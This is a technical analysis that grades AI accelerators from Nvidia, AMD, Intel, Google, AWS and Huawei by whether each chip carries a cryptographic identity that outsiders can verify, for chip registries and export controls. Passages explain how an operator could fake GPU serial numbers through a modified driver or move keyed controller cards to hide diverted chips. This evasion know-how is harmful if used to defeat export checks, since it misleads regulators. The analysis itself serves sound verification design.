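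We can treat older workstation cards like the rest of their generation. The RTX A6000 is an Ampere card and the RTX 6000 Ada is an Ada card, and Nvidia documents no device certificate for either. We can't infer much from the A100 about other Ampere products, including the GeForce RTX 30 gaming cards, because most of them use different chip designs and Microsoft described only the A100. The GeForce RTX 40 series belongs to the Ada generation, for which we have no evidence either way.

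Blackwell gaming and workstation cards may also contain a key. The GeForce RTX 5090 and the workstation versions of the RTX PRO 6000 use the same chip design, GB202, as the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, for which Nvidia documents a full check. The simplest approach would be for Nvidia to burn a key into every GB202 during production and decide later which product each chip goes into. But Nvidia also uses fuses to turn one chip design into several products, so it could just as well reserve the keys for server chips.

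Nvidia's requirements for Corelib add to the uncertainty because they specify a Blackwell GPU without excluding gaming cards. Taken literally, that includes the RTX 5090, although the surrounding documents are about data centres. Trying Corelib on a gaming PC would largely resolve the question, and if it worked, a registry could cover a very widely sold product. For now these cards belong in the unsigned grade, with a note that a key is plausible.

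Jetson modules combine a main processor and a GPU on a small board. Nvidia's GPU attestation instructions don't mention them, but this is weaker evidence that they lack a signed identity than the same omission is for Ada. Jetson has its own boot software and documentation, so a guide for server GPUs wouldn't normally cover it. Jetson's unsigned grade is therefore the least certain one here, and settling it would require studying Jetson's own security features.

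### What the unsigned chips report

A chip without a usable key still has several labels. Software reads the serial number from the InfoROM, a small memory on the board, and the NVML guide states that this number matches the one on the board's tag. The number identifies the board, so if a repair shop moved the GPU chip to a new board, the serial number would stay with the old one.

Nvidia offers the electronic serial number only for products with an InfoROM. Nvidia warns in the nvidia-smi manual that the tool provides "very limited information" for most GeForce cards. Every Nvidia GPU does report a UUID, a long hexadecimal number that the company describes as globally unique and immutable. The UUID isn't printed on the board, so an inspector can't check the reported number against a sticker.

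| Identifier | Who sets it | What it singles out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | The manufacturer | One board | Anyone can move or reprint the sticker |
| Serial number in the InfoROM | The manufacturer | One board | The operator's software can report another number |
| UUID | Nvidia | One GPU, or one partition of a GPU | The operator's software can report another number |
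| Per-device identifier (Pascal generation and later) | Nvidia | One GPU, judging by its name | The operator's software can report another number |
| PCI vendor and device numbers | The PCI standards body and Nvidia | A model | Every card of the model has the same ones |
| PCI bus address | The host computer | A position in one server | It changes when someone moves the card |

The PCI numbers identify a card's model, not the individual card, though they look like serial numbers. Every A100 80GB PCIe card has the same vendor number (0x10DE) and device number (0x20B5), which help the operating system find the right driver. NVML also returns a "board ID", but Nvidia does not guarantee that it will stay the same after a restart.

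A registry that counted every UUID as a chip could overcount by accident. An operator can divide an A100 into as many as seven partitions, and NVML gives each partition its own UUID. The registry could then record one fully divided A100 as eight devices, the GPU itself and its seven partitions.

Deliberate fraud is a bigger problem, because the operator controls the driver, library and command-line tool that the UUID passes through before it is displayed. Nvidia calls the UUID immutable, but at best that describes the number in the hardware. The IBM and Ohio State researchers modified Nvidia's open-source driver, and an operator who can do the same could make it return a different serial number.

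Suppose an operator has registered 100 A100s and secretly shipped 40 of them abroad. When the registry asks for a list of serial numbers, the operator's software reads 60 from the remaining cards and takes the other 40 from a text file. All 100 match the registry's records because the operator supplied those records.

The server's management controller can query an A100 without the driver, over a separate connection called SMBus, but the operator normally runs that controller too and could fake its output. A visiting inspector would do better to start the server from a clean disk with a driver obtained directly from Nvidia. To fake a card's identity, the operator would then need altered firmware, a rewritten InfoROM or a device that imitates a GPU, all of which take more work than editing a text file.

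The labels still help with honest record-keeping, such as finding a company's own cards, processing warranty claims and noticing clerical errors. A mismatch between the sticker and the InfoROM is a good reason to look more closely, but a match is weak evidence of the card's identity if the operator has a reason to deceive.

### Nvidia's families by grade

According to *RPM Installation*, Nvidia's guide to setting up its monitoring service's software, the service's attestation applies to systems with confidential computing off and requires Blackwell or newer chips. Hopper chips work with the service only without attestation. A registry should therefore plan to turn on confidential computing to check an H100, which is a Hopper chip, unless a test shows otherwise. For Rubin, the service's attestation support is better evidence than a product page and brings the family close to the top grade,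 but a published test or a list of working firmware versions would make the evidence much stronger.

| Nvidia family | Evidence of a signed identity | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) and Turing (T4) | Firmware protection only | Unsigned |
| A100, and the A800 version for China | Microsoft describes a factory key and certificate in the A100; no current procedure | Vendor-claimed |
| Other Ampere cards (A40, A10, RTX A6000, GeForce RTX 30) | No device key documented in the GPU; some boards have a separate controller | Unsigned |
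| Ada (L40S, L4, RTX 6000 Ada, GeForce RTX 40) | None found | Unsigned |
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | Documented check, probably only with confidential computing on | Publicly verifiable |
| GH200 | Contains a Hopper GPU, but no documented check for this product | Vendor-claimed |
| Blackwell server products (B200, B300, RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition) | Documented check | Publicly verifiable |
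| GB200 and GB300 | Covered by general Blackwell support, not by name | Publicly verifiable, with less confidence |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards and GeForce RTX 50 | A dormant key is plausible where the chip design matches a supported server card | Unsigned |
| Jetson | Not in the GPU attestation instructions; weak evidence either way | Unsigned, provisionally |
| Rubin | Nvidia lists attestation support in its monitoring service | Vendor-claimed, close to publicly verifiable |

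## What identities do AMD and Intel accelerators carry?

AMD's Instinct GPUs compete directly with Nvidia's data-centre chips, and AMD advertises a signed identity for the newest of them. But it does not appear to publish a root certificate, revocation list or verification tool for any Instinct GPU, so outsiders can't check that identity. AMD publishes all three for its server processors. Intel's accelerators are in much the same position, with even less documentation.

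### What "platform-level" could mean on the MI350

The MI350 series, which AMD introduced in 2025, consists mainly of the MI350X and the faster MI355X. In its MI350X datasheet, AMD lists secure boot, secure firmware updates and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which it says "verifies GPU authenticity". DICE needs a built-in secret, so some part of the product presumably holds a unique one. AMD does not say in the datasheet which part holds the secret, who signs the certificate, or how a customer would check it.

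Eight of these GPU modules plug into a shared board, and the secret could be in each GPU or in a controller on the board. If each GPU has its own secret, a registry could list all eight separately, and each certificate would stay with its chip when the owner moved it. If only the controller has one, the registry gets a single certificate for the board, which could remain valid after someone unplugs the GPUs and ships them abroad.

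AMD's wording suggests that the identity belongs to the controller rather than to each GPU. The MI355X datasheet calls the eight-GPU product a "platform", and both datasheets put "Device Secure Boot" and "Platform-Level" identity in the same sentence, as if they worked at different levels. In a July 2026 brochure for the next generation, AMD (2026) changed the phrase to "device-level DICE identity and attestation", which would be odd if every MI350 already had its own key.

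But AMD (2026) also uses "Platform-Level" for the MI350P, which is a single card for ordinary servers and has no eight-GPU board. The card may have its own controller with a key, or the key may be in the GPU and AMD may be using "platform" loosely. AMD may also have copied the phrase from the earlier datasheets.

A board-level key could be stored on the management card described in ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB*. The eight-GPU boards for the previous generation, the MI300X and MI325X, have a slot for this card, and AMD made it easy to replace. If the MI350 boards work the same way, a key on the card would identify only the card. An owner could move it to a board with eight other GPUs, and it would still answer a challenge as before. The card could prevent this by authenticating each GPU, but then each GPU would need its own key.

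A controller can also report on nearby chips without providing a signed identity. AMD's MA35D video-processing card has a controller that answers SPDM requests for the whole card. According to Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* (AMD bought Xilinx in 2022), the controller can measure ten firmware images, two of its own and eight from the card's two processing chips. The listed capabilities cover measurements without signatures, so an outsider couldn't use them to tell one card from another. AMD may have built the MI350 quite differently, but that chip's support for attestation doesn't by itself show that each GPU has a certificate.

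Someone with access to an eight-GPU board could probably settle this by requesting a certificate chain from every GPU, then moving one GPU to another board and requesting its chain again. If the eight GPUs returned different device certificates, and the moved GPU kept its own, the keys would be in the GPUs. For now, the MI350 series belongs in the vendor-claimed grade, and AMD's certificate may also not identify a GPU at all.

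### The MI300X and MI325X

AMD does not seem to advertise a device identity for the MI300X or MI325X. The closest evidence is in its July 2025 firmware release notes, which list a component called "ROT" (presumably root of trust) for the MI300X, separately from the management controller's firmware (AMD, 2025). The notes don't mention certificates or where this firmware runs.

AMD (2025) gave the same ROT version, 00770000, for the MI325X a month later. The version could belong to a controller that both boards share. It could also belong to firmware inside the GPUs, because the MI325X is essentially an MI300X with more and faster memory.

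The GPUs contain a suitable place for a key, the AMD Secure Processor, which is a small security processor inside many AMD chips. A May 2026 security bulletin (AMD, 2026) describes flaws in this processor and lists the MI300X and MI325X among the affected products. In AMD's server processors, the component of the same name signs attestation reports with a key unique to the chip. The GPUs may have such a key too, but AMD has not said whether they do, so they belong in the unsigned grade.

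AMD has been more open about the quality of the MI300X's firmware. In the Microsoft blog post *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Bryankel (2023) reports that AMD was among the first companies to prototype publishing a short independent security audit, which it did for the MI300X line. Auditors in this scheme examine where the firmware came from, how the maker developed it and whether it has vulnerabilities. Their findings apply to every GPU running that firmware, so they do not help distinguish one MI300X from another.

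### The MI400 series

The evidence is considerably better for the MI455X, the main chip of the MI400 series. In its white paper on the chip's architecture, AMD says the GPU has a root of trust in its own silicon and supports SPDM. AMD also claims support for confidential computing with "Trusted I/O", which relies on device certificates to connect devices to protected virtual machines. Together with the "device-level" wording, these claims make it likely that each MI455X has its own key and certificate.

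AMD still names no public root certificate or checking procedure, so the MI455X is vendor-claimed as well. The white paper doesn't say whether the root of trust is based on Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design that AMD helped start.

It is also unclear how many of these chips customers have. AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the launch date, and ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) describes Helios, AMD's rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, as entering production. But Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, about the same event, calls the chip "upcoming". AMD's identity claims are about the MI455X and may not apply to the MI430X, a chip in the same series that AMD markets for scientific computing and government-backed AI projects.

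### What AMD publishes for its server processors

AMD's EPYC server processors have a signed device identity that its GPUs lack. Each EPYC processor that supports SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, can sign attestation reports with a key unique to that chip and its firmware version. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes the certificate chain, in which AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key.

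Anyone can download these certificates from a public AMD server. The request contains the processor's product name, hardware identifier and firmware security levels, and AMD generates the matching certificate on demand. The server also provides the root certificate and a revocation list for each product family. AMD also publishes a guide to attesting EPYC processors with VirTEE's open-source tools.

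A registry would need to file each chip under its hardware identifier, which AMD includes in every one of these certificates. The certificate's serial number is always zero, and the chip's signing key changes when the owner updates the relevant firmware.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an alternative certificate that cloud companies can use. This certificate identifies the cloud provider instead of the individual chip, so a registry would have to require the per-chip version.

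The specification covers four processor families, code-named Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin. It lists no Instinct GPU, not even the MI300A, which combines processor cores and a GPU in one package.

| Product | What AMD describes | Public root, revocation list and tool | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X and MI325X | Root-of-trust firmware and a security processor | None found | Unsigned, though a key is plausible |
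| MI350X, MI355X and MI350P | "Platform-level" DICE identity | None found | Vendor-claimed, and may not identify a GPU |
| MI455X | "Device-level" DICE identity and a root of trust in the GPU | None found | Vendor-claimed |
| EPYC server processors | A certificate for each chip | All three | Publicly verifiable, but not an accelerator |

### Why the processor cannot vouch for the GPUs

Many AI servers combine EPYC processors with accelerators, but a standard SEV-SNP report covers only the processor, its firmware and the protected virtual machine. Registering the processor therefore doesn't cover the accelerators. If an owner registered a server with two EPYC processors and eight MI300X GPUs, then removed and sold all eight GPUs, both processors would still pass every check.

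AMD designed SEV-SNP to treat attached devices as untrusted. The processor handles a device's memory requests as if they came from the server owner's software (AMD, 2023). The device can't access the virtual machine's private memory, so the virtual machine has to copy data through a shared area that the owner can see.

AMD's remedy is SEV-TIO, short for SEV Trusted I/O, which lets the virtual machine check a device before trusting it. The device must support TDISP, an industry standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines. The check runs as follows:

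1. The AMD Secure Processor opens an encrypted SPDM session with the device, using the identity key in the device's certificate chain.
2. The two agree on keys for encrypting data on the PCIe link, the connection between the processor and the device.
3. The device locks its security settings, so that the owner's software can't alter them during the check.
4. The virtual machine retrieves the device's certificate chain, a report of its firmware and settings, and a description of how it is connected.
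5. The virtual machine checks the chain against a root certificate it trusts and examines the reports. If it accepts them, it gives the device access to private memory.

With SEV-TIO, an inspector could supply the virtual machine and use the processor's attestation to confirm that nobody had altered it. The result would link a particular GPU to a particular processor. It would also make the relay fraud described earlier harder, because the certified device holds the keys that encrypt the working data. An owner who wanted a genuine GPU abroad to answer the challenge while a cheaper one did the work would have to relay all the traffic on the PCIe link.

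SEV-TIO only delivers the certificates, though. The GPU's maker has to issue them, and the virtual machine's owner decides which root to trust. Unless AMD publishes a root for the MI455X, a virtual machine could fetch the chip's certificate chain but not authenticate it. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was also still a technical preview in mid-2025. AMD advertises the MI350P for confidential computing alongside EPYC 9005 processors, but its brochure doesn't mention Trusted I/O or explain how to retrieve a GPU certificate.

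### Signed factory records

AMD also offers a service, aimed partly at export violations, that gives customers a signed record of a chip's manufacture. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* explains that customers scan a barcode or enter the chip's serial number to get the record, which can include the factory, the production lot and the chip's position on the silicon wafer. AMD says the service initially covers its "silicon components", but doesn't say whether these include Instinct GPUs.

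The chip takes no part in the check, so a copied serial number would bring up a genuine record. The records could still help a registry reject invented serial numbers and detect when two owners claim the same chip.

### Intel's Gaudi and data-centre GPUs

Intel has sold two lines of AI accelerator. It acquired the Gaudi line with the start-up Habana Labs in 2019, and it developed the Max and Flex series of data-centre GPUs itself.

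The best evidence of a key in Gaudi is in its open-source Linux driver, which defines a request that sends a nonce to the accelerator's firmware and returns start-up measurements, a signature, and a certificate for the signing key. These are most of the parts of a signed identity, but the driver code doesn't establish that each chip has a different key, and Intel does not appear to publish a root certificate or a tool for checking the response. Gaudi therefore belongs in the vendor-claimed grade. Comparing the certificates from two Gaudi accelerators would show whether they share a key.

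There appears to be no public description of an identity key, a certificate or a check for the Max and Flex GPUs, so they are in the unsigned grade. The lack of a description is weak evidence that they have no key, since Intel may describe one only to large customers.

The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, names SPDM as the attestation standard in its management specification for single accelerator cards and multi-GPU boards. This suggests what large buyers want, but it isn't evidence about any particular Intel product.

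Intel, like AMD, publishes certificates for its server processors, but neither company's certificates can identify the accelerators in the same server. Intel has a procedure for checking Nvidia's GPUs, but there seems to be no public equivalent for Intel's own accelerators.

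## Who can check the identity of a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium chip?

Google runs a careful identity system for its hardware and can check the identity of its recent TPUs, but outsiders have no published way to repeat the check. Using this system for a registry would be difficult because Google keeps all the records and decides who may see them. Amazon lets its cloud customers verify the software on a rented machine that contains its Trainium accelerators, but the result doesn't identify the chips or show how many there are.

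The difference from Nvidia comes mostly from the companies' business models. Nvidia's customers need proof that a chip in somebody else's server is genuine. Google designs TPUs mainly for data centres it runs itself, so for most purposes only Google needs to check them, and it can do that with a private list of keys.

### A security chip beside the TPU

Google's system starts with Titan, a small security chip that the company puts on servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Google designed the first Titans in 2014. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, a Titan might be paired with a server's main processor, its management controller or a machine-learning accelerator.

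Each Titan gets its identity at the factory that packages and tests it, in a secure room with no people inside. A machine connects the new chip to another Titan, called a Scribe, and the two go through these steps:

1. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses. The Scribe never receives the secret.
2. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and puts the public key in a short record about itself.
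3. The Scribe signs this record with its own key, which it loses if anyone unplugs it and takes it out of the room.
4. Google stores the signed record in a registry database.

When a server joins Google's production network, Google's systems look up its Titan's public key in this database. A machine with a counterfeit Titan would fail this check because its key would not be in the database.

Google says the secret never exists outside the chip, whereas outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia kept a copy of each GPU's key. Outsiders still have to take Google's word for the process, as they do Nvidia's. An official with access to the database would be relying on Google's own records. Google could add keys for servers that don't exist, and the official would have no independent root certificate to check them against. The oldest Titans would also cause a practical problem, because Google certified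 them in its own format before the relevant industry standards existed.

A second limitation is that the key identifies the Titan, not the accelerator next to it. A Titan sits between a processor and the memory chip that holds its start-up firmware, and it checks the firmware before letting the processor start. If a technician replaced the accelerator, the Titan would answer a challenge exactly as before. AMD's removable management card might do the same on an Instinct board.

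Google has a related worry about security chips that sit outside the processor they protect, because an attacker can bypass the check by tampering with the fairly slow connection between the two. Google's answer is to put a root of trust inside the processor's package.

### Which TPUs have a key inside the package?

Google names Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, as its design for this. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes how Caliptra and Titan fit into Titanium, Google's name for its family of security hardware. Caliptra signs measurements of a chip's firmware with a hardware-protected key unique to the device. Google gives CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as examples of chips whose firmware Caliptra covers.

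Google last updated the paper in September 2024 and names no TPU generation in it. The architecture it describes could apply to one generation of TPU, to several, or to chips that Google was still designing, so that passage doesn't show that every TPU has its own Caliptra key.

Google was more specific a year later in its technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025), which says that Titanium expanded to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. This implies that the v5e, the v5p and older TPUs predate that expansion. The servers that host them may well have Titan chips, but those identify the server rather than the TPU.

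Google names Titan as the root of trust for Trillium and doesn't mention Caliptra, so the key is most likely on a separate chip beside the TPU rather than in the TPU itself.

The first good evidence of a root of trust inside a TPU is for the seventh generation, Ironwood. *Ironwood*, a Hot Chips slide deck by Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), lists an "integrated root-of-trust" among the chip's features. The listed uses are secure boot and secure testing and debugging, and neither needs a key unique to each chip.

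The same slide also lists hardware support for Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) and Data Object Exchange (DOE), which is stronger evidence that Ironwood has a device identity. Both are parts of PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its accelerators. CMA is the PCIe version of SPDM, and DOE is the mailbox that carries its messages. Google would have little reason to add CMA to a chip it never meant to authenticate, so each Ironwood probably has its own key. The slides don't show whether Google's firmware uses this hardware, who signs the certificates, or whether the root of trust is Caliptra.

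A count of chips would depend heavily on where the keys are. Google mounts four Ironwood chips on a tray and connects up to 9,216 chips in one system. If only the trays had keys, 2,304 identities would cover the 9,216 chips in a full system, and an inspector who challenged every tray could not tell whether a chip had been removed or replaced. If each chip had its own key, the inspector would expect 9,216 separate responses.

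### Who attests to whom in Private AI Compute

The fullest public account of how TPUs fit into Google's identity system comes from Private AI Compute, a privacy product Google launched in November 2025. It sends AI requests from phones to Gemini models running on TPUs. For example, the Recorder app on Pixel phones uses it to summarise transcripts. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promises that no one else can access the user's data, "not even Google".

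Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, and the public summary by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, explains which part of the system checks which. A request goes through roughly these stages:

1. The phone's software already contains a Google public key. The phone sets up an encrypted connection that only a server with access to the matching private key can read.
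2. That private key stays in Keystore, a central Google service. Keystore uses it on behalf of a server only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules all the work on Google's network.
3. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation, which shows that the server is running the expected software in a protected area of a genuine processor.
4. The server passes the request to further servers, and they pass it to the TPUs. The protected servers recognise one another by tokens from Borg Prime.
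5. The machines with the TPUs prove themselves with factory keys bound to their Titans. Google compares their measurements with its internal reference values, and gives a machine the credentials it needs to take part only if they match.

So the TPU machine attests to Google's systems and never to the phone. The phone can verify that the other end of the connection has access to a particular key, but not which TPU did the work, or whether a TPU did it at all. The phone relies on Google to have checked everything after the first connection, an arrangement Google calls "transitive trust".

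Anderson and colleagues call Borg Prime the central gatekeeper. They conclude that outsiders could get at user data only if Google decided as an organisation to allow it, for example by having Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens. This is weaker than a guarantee that not even Google could access the data. They consider this limit unavoidable, since whoever designs the hardware could always build in a way to extract the data, and they judge that users get a high level of protection against a rogue employee.

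Protecting against any single Google employee, but not against Google's management, is reasonable for a privacy product. A registry, however, is meant to catch cheating by the organisation that owns the chips. A system that Google's management could defeat would not help a foreign government count Google's TPUs.

Google lets outsiders check part of the system. Before a program in Private AI Compute handles any requests, Google publishes its hash in a public ledger, so that it can't quietly swap in a different program later. But the ledger lists programs, so each hash appears once whether the program runs on ten TPUs or a hundred thousand.

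Even checking the programs was hard for outsiders in 2025. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and the auditors it admitted could tell whether somebody had compromised a component. Anderson and colleagues also found that Google's instructions for auditors didn't explain how to validate the keys used to sign the published records. An auditor who followed the instructions would have accepted records signed with an attacker's key. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence itself. Google says the aim is to confirm that only approved programs are running, so the evidence may or may not distinguish one machine from another.

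The review provides little evidence about the quality of the factory keys. The consultants looked at the TPU platform as part of the overall architecture, but they concentrated their detailed testing on the communication software, the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and the ledger. Google built this hardened TPU platform for one service, and it is unclear how many of its Trillium machines have the same set-up. Trillium still merits the operator-verified grade because Google describes unique keys, a check against them, and a consequence for failing that check.

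Companies that rent TPUs are not much better placed than phone users to check a chip's identity. Google Cloud offers an attestation service for confidential virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX. But customers can't currently attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines, according to Google documentation cited in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (November 2026). A customer therefore can't use a TPU in a virtual machine that the service covers.

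Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute, its service for private AI requests, to Google's data centres. Google Cloud names Intel TDX, confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Titan among the technologies that support it. Apple may have had other reasons to want Nvidia GPUs, but a company that has to prove to its users what its servers are doing has good reason to prefer an accelerator it can check without asking Google.

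### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google no longer operates every TPU. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs have nearly 100 customers and that customers can now deploy them in their own data centres. TechRadar reports that Oracle has also said it will offer TPUs on its cloud.

TPUs in customers' buildings matter more to an export official than those in Google's own, because they are about as exposed to diversion as Nvidia GPUs. A company could divert a TPU from a Google data centre only with Google's help or by stealing it.

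The change also separates the maker from the operator, which could make verification more credible. Suppose a customer declares 1,000 TPUs and an inspector asks Google to challenge them. Google has less to gain from lying about a customer's chips than about its own, and the customer can't forge an answer without the keys. This would work only if Google could still communicate with the chips and the inspector could watch the check. In its own data centres, Google keeps a machine off the production network if its attestation doesn't match. It is unclear whether a TPU in someone else's building reports to the same systems.

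Google announced the TPU 8tx for governments and regulated companies on 9 November 2026. AMD calls it "the first cloud Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) system to deliver hardware-enforced confidential computing" in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026). If it is the first, then Trillium and Ironwood did not offer this to cloud customers. Google was similarly careful when it described Private AI Compute, saying that the TPU platform had properties "comparable to" those of an ordinary hardware-protected area.

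The 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's new training chip, but its host processor is an AMD EPYC instead of Google's own Axion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. TechRadar reports that the AMD processor checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

That sounds very much like SEV-TIO, AMD's method for letting a virtual machine check a device's certificate chain. If the 8tx works this way, each of its TPUs must have a certificate, and a customer's virtual machine needs the right root certificate to check it against. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished, and the name of that root would be one of the most useful to publish.

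If Google publishes the root certificate along with a checking tool, the 8tx will move into the top grade with Nvidia's chips. Google could instead run a service that tells customers whether their evidence is valid. A registry could also use that service, but it would have to rely on Google's answer each time because it couldn't check the signatures itself.

Google, at least, has a commercial reason to let outside companies check the identity of its TPUs. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to put the 8tx in their own data centres. He argued that the technology makes it harder for a data centre's operators to get at sensitive data, even in a third party's facility. An AI company that places its model on such a machine can't rely on the building's owner to confirm that the TPU is genuine, so it needs a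 check that doesn't depend on the owner.

The 8t has the same silicon as the 8tx, so it probably contains the same identity hardware, but Google has announced the new check only for the version with the AMD host. Neither is widely available. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, marks all four eighth-generation systems "coming soon", while Trillium and Ironwood are generally available.

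### What Amazon's attestation covers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out its Trainium accelerators as parts of virtual machines called instances. In September 2025, AWS launched EC2 instance attestation, which lets customers verify that their instances, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs", are running only trusted software (AWS, 2025). AWS measures the software on the instance but does not attest the AI chips themselves.

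AWS's servers run on the Nitro System, a set of components that includes storage and networking cards, a minimal hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines), and the Nitro Security Chip. The chip protects the server's firmware and acts as the hardware root of trust. AWS also gives instances a NitroTPM, a virtual version of the trusted platform module, which is a security component in many computers that stores keys and records what software has started.

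AWS sets out the procedure in AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* and AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025):

1. The customer builds a machine image, which is a complete copy of the software the instance will run, and calculates reference measurements from it.
2. The customer starts an instance from the image.
3. The customer runs a command on the instance, which returns a signed document with the instance's measurements. The customer can also have it include a public key, other data, or a nonce from an outside service that wants to be sure the document is fresh.
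4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values.

AWS's key management service can act as the verifier. For example, a hospital could store encrypted patient records and configure the service to decrypt them only for an instance whose measurements match the approved image. If somebody changed the software, the measurements would change and the service would not decrypt the records.

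AWS's arrangement is more open than Google's in one respect, because AWS says a customer can use it to prove "to any party" what an instance is running. An outsider can get the result without access to AWS's internal systems, but it covers the instance's software rather than the chip's identity.

If a customer starts the same image on two different Trainium servers, the measurements in the attestation documents will match because the software is the same. The documents may distinguish one instance from another, but an instance is a virtual machine, and AWS can run many of them in succession on the same hardware. A registry operator who collected 1,000 of these documents could not tell whether they came from 1,000 servers or from one. Trainium chips that AWS keeps idle, or uses without attestation, would not appear in any document.

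A customer could partly get around this by using the field for extra data. The customer would write a program that reads the number of chips and their labels from the Trainium driver and copies them into the signed document, then put that program in the measured image. The verifier would know from the measurements that the program was the agreed one, so the customer could not have altered the results.

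AWS could have faked the result, however, because it controls the hardware and the hypervisor that the driver relies on. On an instance with Nvidia GPUs, the same program could include a signed report from each GPU, where AWS makes these reports available. AWS could not forge one without that GPU's key. On a Trainium instance, the program could include such a report only if the chip had a key to sign it with.

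### Does Trainium have a key of its own?

AWS doesn't mention a private key in its accelerators when it explains how it protects AI work. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, slides for a 2026 conference on confidential computing, AWS vice president Wilson (2026) presents the Nitro Security Chip as the root of trust. Wilson says that Nitro attestation extends trust to AI workloads and that measured machine images give cryptographic proof of what is running.

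This is only weak evidence about Trainium2 and Trainium3, because AWS wrote these documents to explain Nitro to people who rent its machines, not to describe either chip's hardware. A Trainium chip could have a unique key that AWS uses for repairs or stock control without the documents mentioning it.

AWS has less reason than Nvidia to offer customers a certificate for each chip. AWS says its confidential computing is always on and that, by design, none of its operators can access data customers send to an accelerator. The customer relies on AWS having built the whole server properly, so a certificate for one chip inside it would add little.

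AWS has put serious work into justifying that reliance. NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's security claims in 2023 and affirmed them, according to Wilson. In 2026 AWS introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that it keeps virtual machines separate. Neither the review nor the proof shows how many accelerators AWS has. The proof covers how the software behaves, regardless of how many servers run it.

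A customer with a Trainium instance could improve on this evidence by searching the chip's driver for a request that returns a certificate, like the one in the driver for Intel's Gaudi. If the driver has one, comparing certificates from two chips would show whether each has its own key. Until somebody reports such a result, Trainium2 and Trainium3 belong in the unsigned grade.

### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

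Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, called Maia and MTIA, mainly for their own data centres. As with a TPU, the questions are whether each chip has its own certified key and who can check it. Until someone has searched the two companies' hardware documents for the answers, both chips should stay ungraded, and a careful estimate of what a registry could cover should leave them out.

### The cloud companies' chips by grade

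| Chip | Where the key sits | Who certifies it | Who can verify the chip's identity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e, v5p and earlier | No key documented in the TPU; the host server may have a Titan | Google, for the Titan | Nobody, as far as Google's documents show | Unsigned |
| Trillium | Most likely in a Titan beside the TPU | Google | Google, through the Titan | Operator-verified |
| Ironwood | Probably in the chip, as well as in a Titan | Presumably Google | Google | Operator-verified |
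| TPU 8t, 8i and 8i Max | Probably in the chip | Presumably Google | Presumably Google | Operator-verified, provisionally; not yet generally available |
| TPU 8tx | Probably in the chip | Presumably Google | The AMD host processor; no public root known | Vendor-claimed; not yet generally available |
| Trainium2 and Trainium3 | No chip key in AWS's descriptions of Nitro | AWS signs a statement about the instance's software only | Nobody outside AWS | Unsigned, provisionally |
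| Maia and MTIA | Not established | Not established | Not established | Ungraded |

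## What do Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators carry?

Huawei says its Ascend accelerators contain a hardware root of trust and can produce a report that includes the chip's identity. Huawei does not appear to publish the root certificate an outsider would need to check that report. Hygon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, publishes both a root certificate and code for checking its accelerators. Chinese data centres also use Nvidia's H20 and H800, which the Hopper check covers.

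### Huawei's claim

In a September 2025 white paper on the security of its computing products, Huawei (2025) says that Ascend chips have a built-in root of trust, and that such roots support secure boot and DICE. It also describes a protected mode, NPU TEE (trusted execution environment), that stops the host computer's administrator from reading models and data on the chip. The root of trust is used to attest the software running on the chip, and the attestation report contains "the NPU identity and security status".

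This contradicts the common assumption that Ascend chips have only a serial number. But "identity" could mean that the report identifies a specific chip, or only that the report comes from a genuine Ascend. DICE makes the first more likely, because it starts from a secret that should be different for each chip.

Another feature in the white paper suggests that each chip has a unique secret. Huawei can scramble an AI model's weights with secret values bound to one NPU, so that the model runs only on that chip. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since a chip could generate and store such values after it left the factory, without Huawei certifying a key for it.

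The claim's wording is also not specific to Ascend. Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, a page about its Kunpeng server processors, contains almost the same paragraph and adds that Huawei programs a root key into fuses. Huawei may well do the same in Ascend chips, but it may also have adapted a standard paragraph without checking whether each detail applied to Ascend.

### The chip, the management controller and the TPM

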